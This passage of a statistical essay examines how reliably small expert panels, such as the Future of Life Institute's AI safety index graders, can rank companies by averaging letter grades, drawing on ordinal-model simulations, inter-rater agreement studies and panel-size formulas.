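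FLI could let readers sort its rankings in this way by publishing how many graders gave each letter to each company in each domain. Seven numbers per company and domain would be enough for readers to see where the cumulative shares cross and how uneven the steps between letters would have to be to change the order.

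## Simulations and reanalyses of averaged ratings

The latent quality of safety frameworks is unobserved, so nobody can check a ranking against it. In a simulation, a researcher can make this check by setting the quality of two invented items, generating grades for them by computer, and seeing whether the average grades put them in the right order. Simulation studies have reached opposite conclusions about averaging ranked labels, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake.

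### The ordered-probit model

The ordered-probit model describes how a framework's latent quality could turn into a letter grade. Each grader forms an impression of the framework, which is a point on a continuous scale. The impressions follow a normal distribution. Its mean, $\mu$, is the framework's latent quality, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how much the graders' impressions differ. Thresholds divide the scale into bands, one for each grade, and each grader gives the grade whose band contains their impression.

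If $\theta_k$ is the threshold between label $k$ and the next label up, the probability that a grader gives label $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\theta_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The lowest label has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. The highest has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

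Suppose the labels run from F to A, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and framework Q has a latent quality of 0.5 and a spread of 1.5. The probability that an expert gives Q a D is Φ(1/1.5) − Φ(0) = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The table gives the other probabilities for Q and those for three other invented frameworks. It also gives the mean grade each would get from a very large panel if the letters were scored from 0 to 4.

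| Framework | Latent quality | Spread | F | D | C | B | A | Mean of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 25% | 16% | 7% | 2% | 0.87 |
| R | 0.2 | 1.5 | 58% | 23% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 0.69 |
| S | −0.13 | 1.5 | 66% | 20% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.52 |

P and Q are equally good, but Q has a much higher mean. S is clearly worse than P but has the same mean, and R is also worse than P but has a higher mean. Uneven steps between letter grades can't explain these mismatches, because the thresholds are evenly spaced and line up with the codes.

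### False, missed and reversed differences

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call these errors false alarms, misses and inversions. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales (ranked answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the labels as numbers. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternatives, puts the number of articles at 68. The survey shows how common the practice is, but not how often it led to a wrong conclusion.

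*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how the errors arise with a graph of the mean of the codes against latent quality for groups with different spreads. Two groups with equal latent means have very different coded means, two with different latent means have equal coded means, and in a third pair the group with the higher latent mean has the lower coded mean. P, Q, R and S show the same three errors on a scale of letter grades.

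*Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post about the paper, compares two movies using real viewer ratings of one to five stars. A t test, the standard test for a difference between two means, strongly favoured one movie, while the ordered-probit model strongly favoured the other. The ordered-probit model also matched the distribution of ratings much more closely.

The ordered-probit answer isn't obviously right, though. A commenter pointed out that one movie had ten times as many ratings as the other. He also noticed that the movie with the lower latent mean differed mainly in having fewer one-star ratings and more four-star ones, which most people would take to mean it was better. The post's author replied that the latent mean shouldn't be the only guide to a movie's quality, and that the results were hard to interpret because the reviewers had selected themselves.

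Researchers know the true order in a simulation but not with real ratings, where the order that an ordered-probit model gives depends on the assumption that impressions follow a bell curve on the latent scale. As Bond and Lang argued about happiness, stretching that scale can reverse the order again when the spreads differ. The movie example therefore shows that two reasonable methods can disagree completely, but not which is correct.

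### Crowding at the lowest grade

Unequal spread has little effect on the mean in the middle of the scale. If a framework's latent quality is exactly 2, the middle of the C band, generous and harsh impressions cancel out and the mean is 2.00 whatever the spread. At 2.3, tripling the spread from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the mean only from 2.30 to 2.25.

Near the bottom of the scale, high and low impressions no longer cancel, because no grade is lower than F. A grader who thinks far better of Q than most do can give it a B or an A, but one who thinks far worse of it can only give an F, the same as a grader who finds it slightly too weak for a D. Disagreement therefore raises the mean, and a framework that divides the panel can score higher than a better one that everybody finds poor.

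Even stochastic dominance doesn't rule this out. Suppose two frameworks both belong in the F band. One has a latent quality of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and the other has a latent quality of −0.2 and a spread of 1.5. The worse framework gets a D or better from 32% of graders, compared with 16% for the better one. The worse one also has the larger share of grades at or above C, B and A, so its average is higher under every coding.

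Publishing the standard deviation of the coded grades would not always reveal the problem, because crowding hides disagreement. That standard deviation is 0.54 for P and 0.56 for a framework with a latent quality of −1 and a spread of 1.5, although graders' impressions of the second framework differ three times as much. *Robustness of statistical methods*, which simulated crowding at the ends of a scale, likewise found that for several distributions the variance falls towards zero as the crowding becomes extreme.

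Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, measured how a t test performs when many scores sit at the limit of a scale. They simulated people who took a test twice and whose scores could not exceed a maximum, so scores piled up at the top of the scale, as Fs do at the bottom. The true scores had the same mean both times, so a correct test should have found a difference in only 5% of samples. But when 30% of the first scores were at the maximum and the true scores were 1.5 times as spread out the second time, the t test found a difference in 23.4% of samples of 50 people and 99.2% of samples of 500. The estimated difference was off by about 0.18 standard deviations at every sample size, so larger samples made the test more likely to find a difference that didn't exist. When the spreads were equal, the rate stayed close to 5%.

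Crowding can also hide a real change. Wang and Li reanalysed a memory test in which 96 young adults tried to recall 12 words. A third got a perfect score on one occasion and 42% on the next. The ordinary average rose by 0.18 words. With a Tobit model, which treats a perfect score as "at least 12", the estimated rise was 0.38. The p-value fell from 0.094 to 0.045, but the doubling of the estimate matters more.

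Whether an F hides differences in quality depends on what the grade means. Wang and Li distinguish a score that has hit a limit from a true extreme value, such as drinking no alcohol. A company with no framework is arguably at a true zero, whereas two bad documents that both get an F may differ a lot. A regulator who considers every F equally worthless could still accept Q's lead over P, because the graders who put Q above an F rate it more highly.

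In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index, where a third of the domain grades are Fs, spread in the reviewers' grades is most likely to distort the order at the bottom of the table. The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance, which could have raised those companies' means above that of a slightly better company on which everyone agreed. Z.ai's overall lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is much too small to withstand this effect. Spread matters far less in the part of the scale where Anthropic and OpenAI are.

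### Jamieson, Norman and the meaning of "robust"

The evidence for averaging comes largely from a long-running argument about which statistical test to use. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, agreed with Stevens and told researchers in medical education to use medians and rank-based tests. Paraphrasing an earlier paper, she wrote that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She also passed on the useful advice that anyone who treats a score of 3 as a measurement should be able to answer the question "3 what?" The only unit available for Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is grade points.

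Geoff Norman defended the usual practice in 2010, arguing that studies going back to the 1930s had shown ordinary tests of means and correlations to be robust when samples are small, data aren't normally distributed or scales are ordinal. In this literature, "robust" means only that a test keeps to its stated rate of false positives when the data break its assumptions. At the 5% level, for example, a robust test reports a difference in about 5% of samples when two groups have the same mean. Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, agreed with most of Norman's article but warned that such a test can still miss many real differences.

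Recent simulations support Norman on false alarms. In *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*, Huh and Gim (2025) started from a normal distribution, moved values outside fixed limits to the nearest limit, and cut the range into two to seven equal bands, one for each label. They ran t tests on groups of 30 to 500, with 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. The false alarm rate was between 4.6% and 5.5% for every number of labels. Little information was lost with five or more labels. With 30 people per group and a difference of half a standard deviation, the test detected the difference in 44% of samples with five labels and 47% with the uncut scores. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* also used simulations, found only a modest loss, and suggests making samples about 25% larger to compensate.

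Having many ratings at one label doesn't by itself make these tests unreliable either. DeWees, Mazza and colleagues, in *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology*, simulated patients' ratings with 40% to 90% of answers at the lowest label. In samples of 5 to 150, t tests had acceptable error rates and detected more real differences than rank-based tests.

These results don't contradict Liddell and Kruschke's, because the two groups mostly tested different claims. DeWees and colleagues asked whether a t test gives correct answers about the means of the coded numbers, while Liddell and Kruschke asked whether those means put latent quality in the right order. For P and Q, a t test that finds a difference correctly detects one between the mean codes, 0.52 and 0.87, but that difference misrepresents the frameworks' latent quality. *Levels of measurement and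 statistical analyses* (2021) makes a similar distinction between what numbers measure and what a test assumes about them.

Huh and Gim do compare the labels with an underlying continuous score, but they report no test in which two groups had the same mean and different spreads. This omission matters because the critics' reversals occur only when spreads are unequal, and the defenders are right when they are equal. If two frameworks have the same spread and graders use the same thresholds for both, the better framework has the larger share of grades at or above every label. Its mean is then higher under any coding, so averaging orders the two correctly, apart from chance. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) has since made the case for ordinal models in human-computer interaction research.

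### From large samples to seven graders

Huh and Gim's smallest groups had 30 members and Wang and Li's had 50, several times the size of a safety panel. DeWees and colleagues used groups as small as five, but a general finding of robustness doesn't rule out failures in very small panels. If each of seven graders independently has a 90% chance of giving an F, all seven will do so in 0.9⁷ = 48% of panels. The standard deviation is then zero, and the usual confidence interval shrinks to a single point at 0, below the true mean. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true mean at most 52% of the time.

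Unequal spread also affects small panels, but chance makes the effect harder to see. If graders form their impressions independently, a panel of seven would rank R above P nearly 60% of the time, even though P is better. It would get the order right about 30% of the time and produce a tie otherwise. A panel of 100 would put R first about 93% of the time, because adding graders reduces random error but not the bias caused by unequal spread.

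Averaging over more questions has the same limit. In Huh and Gim's simulations with five labels and 100 people per group, combining ten unrelated questions raised the detection rate for a small difference from 27% to 99%. When the questions had a correlation of 0.5, the rate rose only to 48%. But Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measures did not fix false alarms, misses or inversions, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Averaging FLI's six domains would not correct the order of the companies if the graders disagreed about the same company in most domains.

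FLI doesn't publish a test of whether the gaps between companies exceed chance, so the robustness studies support a procedure that its league table doesn't use. Rank-based tests, which Jamieson prefers, wouldn't help a panel of seven much either. The simplest one counts how many graders prefer each of two frameworks. If all seven prefer the same one, the p-value is 0.016, but a single dissenter raises it to 0.125, so the test can find a difference at the 5% level only when the panel is unanimous.

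Ordered-probit models do not easily solve the problem of reversals, because they need an estimate of how much graders differ over each framework. Even with seven exact measurements from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. If all seven graders give an F, any sufficiently low latent quality fits the data. Assuming the same spread for every framework makes the model more stable, but it ignores the differences in spread that cause the reversals.

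## Observed agreement among experts who rate the same material

How badly disagreement distorts an average depends on how much experts disagree, and measuring that requires several experts to rate the same material separately. FLI and SaferAI don't publish such data for safety frameworks, but researchers in other fields have collected it for psychiatrists rating chatbot responses, scientists rating grant applications, and committees choosing conference papers. Individual experts agreed only weakly in all three cases, although part of the apparent disagreement is an artifact of the statistics.

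### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose two graders assess four frameworks, with A to F coded as 4 to 0.

| Framework | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (4) | C (2) | 3 |
| 2 | B (3) | D (1) | 2 |
| 3 | B (3) | D (1) | 2 |
| 4 | C (2) | F (0) | 1 |

The graders agree perfectly about the order and differ by two letters every time. Whether that counts as good agreement depends on the statistic.

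The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Let $V_f$ be the variance due to differences between frameworks, $V_s$ the variance due to graders' severity, and $V_r$ whatever remains. The ICC for a single grader, and for the average of $n$ graders, is

$$\text{ICC}_1=\frac{V_f}{V_f+V_s+V_r}\qquad\qquad \text{ICC}_n=\frac{V_f}{V_f+(V_s+V_r)/n}$$

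In the table, the framework means (3, 2, 2, 1) have a variance of 0.67, the grader means (3 and 1) have a variance of 2, and the residual variance is zero. So the single-grader ICC is 0.67/2.67 = 0.25, and the ICC for the average of the two graders is 0.67/1.67 = 0.40. The "consistency" version of the ICC leaves out $V_s$, so it ignores differences in severity and equals 1.00 here.

Weighted kappa compares two graders' observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Larger gaps between grades count for more, usually because the gaps are squared. The observed squared gap is 4 for every framework and the expected squared gap is 5, so kappa is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20.

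Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar ratio but works for any number of graders. To get the expected disagreement, it pools all the grades and compares every pair. The eight grades form 28 pairs with an average squared gap of 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 4/3.43 = −0.17. (Measuring gaps by rank instead of by code gives −0.22.) A negative alpha means that grades for the same framework differ more, on average, than two grades drawn at random from the pool. This can happen even when graders put the frameworks in the same order, as these two did.

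The relevant figure for a league table is 1.00, provided both graders assess every company. A regulator with a pass mark of C should be concerned about the 0.25, because Grader 1 would pass all four frameworks and Grader 2 would pass only one.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 responses from four AI models. The models were responding to invented messages about depression, psychosis, addiction, ADHD and other conditions. The messages varied in how serious the symptoms were and how openly the writer described them.

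The psychiatrists scored each response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, practising on other examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha | Mean from A | Mean from B | Mean from C |
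|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Magnitude of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
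| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor falls below 0.40 with one rater. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises six of the eight factors into the "fair" range of 0.40 to 0.59.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. A difference in severity is enough to explain the negative alpha, as with the two graders above. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is close to C's overall rate, so C's score depended little on A's. The ICC for this factor is slightly positive, which also counts against the psychiatrists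 having ranked the responses in opposite orders.

They interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards to find out why they had disagreed. A first considered whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, which a cold but safe response might discourage. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the response explicitly stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

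Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which no amount of calibration would reconcile. The interviews support the idea that they had different standards, but a more clearly worded rubric might have removed some of the disagreement. On boundaries, a 4 requires a "clear role statement", which is close to what C demanded. The description of a 2 combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis, so a response that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither level.

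The ratings also don't match the philosophies very neatly. Of the three experts, C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, where a 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet the paper describes C as seeing the responses as the most harmful and the least adequate. C was severe about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm, so adding a constant to all of C's scores would correct some factors and make others worse. Similarly, an FLI grader could be severe about governance and generous about safety frameworks.

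The study also found more disagreement on dangerous topics. The average distance from the three psychiatrists' mean was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, but 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced the greatest divergence, although in their table the average distance is slightly larger, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The effect of topic is real but modest, and C's strictness about boundaries matters more.

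### Whether an average is a compromise nobody holds

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces "arithmetic compromises" that match no expert's judgment. This is often true. If A and B give a response a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the mean is 3.3, which none of them chose. But the same is true of most averages. If three people guess the weight of an ox, the mean may match none of their guesses and still be the best estimate available.

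The objection is stronger if the experts aren't estimating the same thing. A and C seem to have meant different things by good boundaries, and a developer can't tell from a mean of 3.3 whether to add a disclaimer. This matters less to a developer who only wants to rank the responses, because C's nearly constant scores lower every average by about the same amount. The order on boundaries is therefore mostly the one A and B would have produced alone.

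The claim is strongest where experts rank things differently, because the average then blends their priorities in proportions that nobody chose. On active listening, differences in severity can't explain most of the disagreement, since the three psychiatrists' means lie within 0.4 points of each other and the single-rater ICC is still only 0.295. The rest could come from different priorities or from inconsistency, and the data can't separate the two because each psychiatrist rated each response only once. The interviews suggest that different priorities contributed, but people can usually explain even careless scores after the fact.

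Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Three raters are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much after careful preparation, but too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The confidence interval for the pooled ICC is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293, because there were so many responses, but a different third psychiatrist could easily have moved the ICC outside it. Framework graders have an easier task in one respect, since they don't have to imagine who will read the document and in what state of mind.

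### Grant applications and the range of quality

Grant review offers far larger samples. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews by 6,014 reviewers from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Single-reviewer ICCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, much like the psychiatrists'. Averaging each application's reviews, usually three to five, gave ICCs from 0.50 to 0.65. Specialists in an application's field disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would disagree less, so choosing more expert graders may not produce more agreement.

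Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the ratings or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer converted weaknesses into a score consistently, but differently from the other reviewers. This resembles graders using letter grades differently more than graders failing to see flaws.

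But all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually. The ICC is a share of the total variation, so it falls when the things rated are alike, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications, each rated by three reviewers. The single-rater ICC was 0.37 across all 72. When they recalculated it for only the highest-scoring applications, it was much lower and in several cases exactly zero. They conclude that Pier and colleagues' result is compatible with reasonable agreement over the full range of applications.

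The same effect appears in the Norwegian data. Reviewers at one funder, the Foundation Dam, were on average only 0.54 points from the mean for their application, the smallest gap among the four funders. Yet Dam also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its scores were bunched together. The Kavli Trust's reviewers were one point from the mean on average, but its ICC was higher, at 0.26, because its scores were more spread out. Bunching probably also explains part of the psychiatrists' low ICCs, since the chatbot responses mostly scored close to 4 and the average distance from the mean was only about half a point.

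### When a second panel judges the same material

An ICC estimates how well two panels would agree. A few organisers have checked this directly by having two or more panels rate the same material.

Pier (2017) recruited experienced NIH reviewers into four panels that each discussed and scored the same pool of applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement among individual reviewers, measured by alpha, was 0.084 before discussion. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.665 within panels but was −0.052 between panels. Discussion had brought the members of each panel closer to a common view, but that view differed from panel to panel.

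The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has run a larger version of this test twice. In 2014, its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of them. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55.

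By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many people thought its reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found almost the same result (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees differed on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 after discussion and the authors' replies.

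Much of this disagreement came from borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of papers on which the two committees disagreed to explain the difference. In 48% of answers, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so unanimity in one small panel does not prove that another would agree.

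The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only 3 in common. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar pattern in grant review. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of top-scoring ones. Their scores were closer together for the top applications, but they disagreed more about funding because the cutoff fell within the range of those scores.

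### Error, severity and different priorities

These studies mix three sources of disagreement, and averaging affects each of them differently. One can write the coded grade that grader $g$ gives framework $i$ as

$$x_{gi}=q_i+s_g+d_{gi}+e_{gi}$$

Here $q_i$ is the part of the grade that all graders share, $s_g$ is the grader's severity, and $d_{gi}$ is how far the grader's priorities favour or count against this framework. The last term, $e_{gi}$, is random error, which is whatever would change if the same person graded the framework again on another day. Hesselberg and colleagues call the last three level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, names they take from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein.

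Averaging works best on random error. If errors are independent, the average of seven graders has a seventh of the error variance of one grader, whoever the graders are.

Graders' severity cancels out when comparing companies that the same people graded, but a severe panel still lowers the whole industry's grades, and will do so again next year if its members return. Drawing more graders at random makes the panel's average severity more typical, but having the same people regrade does not change it.

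Disagreement that comes from different priorities is harder to deal with. Suppose framework T has precise thresholds but no independent oversight, and framework O has good oversight but vague thresholds. Four of seven graders care most about thresholds and give T a B and O a D. The other three care most about oversight and do the reverse. T averages (4 × 3 + 3 × 1)/7 = 2.14 and O averages 1.86. If someone who cares most about oversight replaced one of the four, the order would reverse. Having the same seven people grade both frameworks again wouldn't change the result. A bigger panel, if chosen to represent experts as a group, would give a more stable estimate of what they prefer, but it couldn't settle whether thresholds matter more than oversight.

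Cortes and Lawrence estimated some of these parts from about 6,000 review scores. The variance was 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for severity (9% of the total) and 1.27 for the remainder. Severity also mattered little in Norway, where removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced average disagreement by about 1.5%. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries show that one very strict member can still matter a great deal on a small panel.

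Cortes and Lawrence describe the remaining 1.27 as subjective opinion and conclude that about half of a typical score, once corrected for severity, is subjective. Half is better understood as an upper limit, because their model includes random error in the same term. To separate reviewers' priorities from error, the same reviewer would have to judge the same paper twice without remembering the first score, and neither NeurIPS experiment included that.

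Their figures also suggest that averaging reviewers' scores raised agreement between committees less than it should have. They calculate an expected correlation between committees of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, close to the observed 0.55. But that formula is for two single reviewers. For two averages of three independent reviewers, it would be 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, well above the observed value. Their simulation with three reviewers per paper also overestimated agreement. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, but the real figure was about half. With only 166 papers, chance may explain part of the shortfall. Reviewers of the same copy may also have influenced each other, in which case some of the "shared quality" was an opinion that only one committee held.

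### What this implies for framework graders

Nobody can calculate an ICC, a kappa or an alpha from the averages that FLI publishes, but a very low average limits how much the graders can have disagreed. If an F stands for any domain mean below 0.7, the codes for seven graders' grades add up to less than 4.9. Two grades of B- would add up to 5.4, so at most one of the seven graders can have given a B- or better. The graders must have agreed at least that much on each of the six Fs for existential safety in the 2026 Index.

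The companies FLI grades range from those with no safety framework to those with long and detailed ones, a much wider range than in the grant studies' 25 fundable applications. FLI's graders would therefore probably agree well across the whole table, and the ICC could be high. But a high ICC would be little evidence that they can tell Anthropic's framework from OpenAI's, where the range is narrow. NeurIPS's experience with its best papers suggests that graders may struggle with such distinctions.

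Other apparent signs of agreement are weaker than they look. SaferAI's team discussed its scores until few disagreements remained, but the NIH panels also reached fairly good internal agreement and still differed from one another. Six of FLI's seven graders had also graded the previous edition, so a company's score could stay the same between editions because the graders kept their standards and priorities. A new panel might have given a different score both times.

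FLI could publish the ICC for each domain without revealing any individual's grades. The estimates would be rough with only nine companies, but FLI could calculate one ICC for all nine and another for the leading companies alone. The ICC for the leading companies would be more useful to anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

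## How many graders a panel needs

A larger panel gives a steadier average, and the gain is easy to calculate if graders' errors are independent. Seven graders who disagree moderately can tell a good framework from a poor one, but not a C from a C+. Adding graders helps much less when they tend to make the same errors.

### The standard error of a panel mean

Suppose seven graders give a framework two Bs, three Cs and two Ds. With B, C and D coded as 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.82. FLI doesn't publish how much its graders' scores vary, so a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points is an assumption, though disagreement of that size is fairly ordinary.

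Seven other experts would probably produce a slightly different mean. The *standard error* measures how much the mean varies from panel to panel. If each grade contains an independent random error with variance $s^2$, the errors of $n$ graders add up to a total with variance $ns^2$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $s^2/n$. The standard error is the square root of that:

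$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{7}}=0.30$$

A 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors to either side of the mean, or about ±0.74. The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96, which applies when the spread is known, because seven grades give only a rough estimate of the spread. For a mean of 2.00, the interval runs from 1.26 to 2.74, which is D to B- on FLI's scale.

Because the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of graders, greater precision soon requires a much larger panel. Twenty graders, roughly the number Alaga and colleagues hoped for, would narrow the interval to ±0.37. Narrowing it to ±0.15, half the usual step between neighbouring grades, would take about 110.

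The interval also doesn't include uncertainty about which coding is right. If the organisers coded B, C and D as 4, 2 and 1, the same seven grades would give 2.29 ± 1.16.

It also assumes that the organisers drew the graders at random from some larger group of experts. FLI chose its panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, which is sensible but isn't random. If the people it tends to invite are stricter than most experts, the mean will be too low however many of them it invites.

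### Kaplan's calculation for the NIH

In 2008 a working group advised the NIH to use at least four reviewers per grant application. The NIH then scored applications from 1.0 to 5.0 and averaged the scores to two decimal places, and a difference of 0.01 could decide who got funding. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, turned the standard error around to ask how many reviewers such precision would require:

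$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{L}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of reviewers' scores and $L$ is the largest acceptable error. If $\sigma$ is 1, a panel needs four reviewers for an $L$ of one point, 384 for 0.1, and almost 40,000 for 0.01.

Kaplan and colleagues had no suitable NIH data, so they took the spread of 1 from undergraduates' ratings of ten short movie proposals, each scored from 1 to 5 by an average of 48 raters. Their formula also slightly overstates the precision of small panels because it treats the spread as known. When the spread has to be estimated from the panel's own scores, four reviewers give an interval of ±1.6, and it takes seven to get within one point.

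A funder with a fixed budget has to draw the line somewhere, and it can reasonably do so without 40,000 reviewers. Two applications that really differ by 0.01 are about equally good, so choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. This argument is weaker for a public scorecard, where readers may take a change in letter grade as news. FLI also publishes overall scores to two decimals. Even if errors were independent across its six domains, a precision of ±0.01 would take about 4,100 graders in each.

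### The Spearman-Brown formula

A standard error of 0.30 hardly matters if frameworks range from F to A, but it swamps the differences if they all lie between C and C+. The ICC takes this into account. If $r$ is its value for one grader, the reliability of a panel of $n$ is

$$R_n=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/n}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for $n$ gives the panel size for any target:

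$$n=\frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

A panel reliability of 0.8 means the error variance is a quarter of the variance in real quality. If real quality and error both follow a bell curve, such a panel would put about 85% of randomly chosen pairs of frameworks in the right order. For this target, the formula reduces to $4(1-r)/r$.

| Single-grader reliability | Where a value like this occurs | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Graders needed for 0.8 |
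|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | NeurIPS reviewers, after correction for severity | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.295 | Psychiatrists on active listening | 0.56 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.087 | Psychiatrists on boundaries and disclaimers | 0.22 | 0.40 | 42 |

So seven graders could be plenty or far too few, depending on a value of $r$ that FLI hasn't published.

An estimate of $r$ from another field, or even from another set of companies, also can't be safely reused, because $r$ falls when the things being rated are alike. A panel large enough to distinguish Anthropic from Mistral could be far too small to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

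### Reviewer numbers in practice

The most direct estimate of how many graders a panel needs comes from an experiment on grant review. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed scores from 412 scientists, who each read three of 48 proposals, so that every proposal had at least 21 reviewers. On overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, a panel of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5.

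Those two figures fit the Spearman-Brown formula with a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.077. By the same formula, seven reviewers would reach 0.37, and reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers. The NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, half of them only after revision, so their narrow range of quality probably explains some of the low reliability. The reviewers also worked without the discussion that normally follows, which might have brought their scores closer together.

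Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, and three reviewers' ratings together had a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but isn't necessarily a good way to judge a scientist. Framework graders could likewise become more reliable by counting numerical thresholds, whether or not the thresholds are good.

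Written comments were even less consistent. Counts of particular kinds of words, such as praise or negations, would have needed at least 86 reviewers to reach 0.5. Such counts are crude, because two reviewers can describe the same flaw in different words, so they are weak evidence of whether a company can learn from graders' comments.

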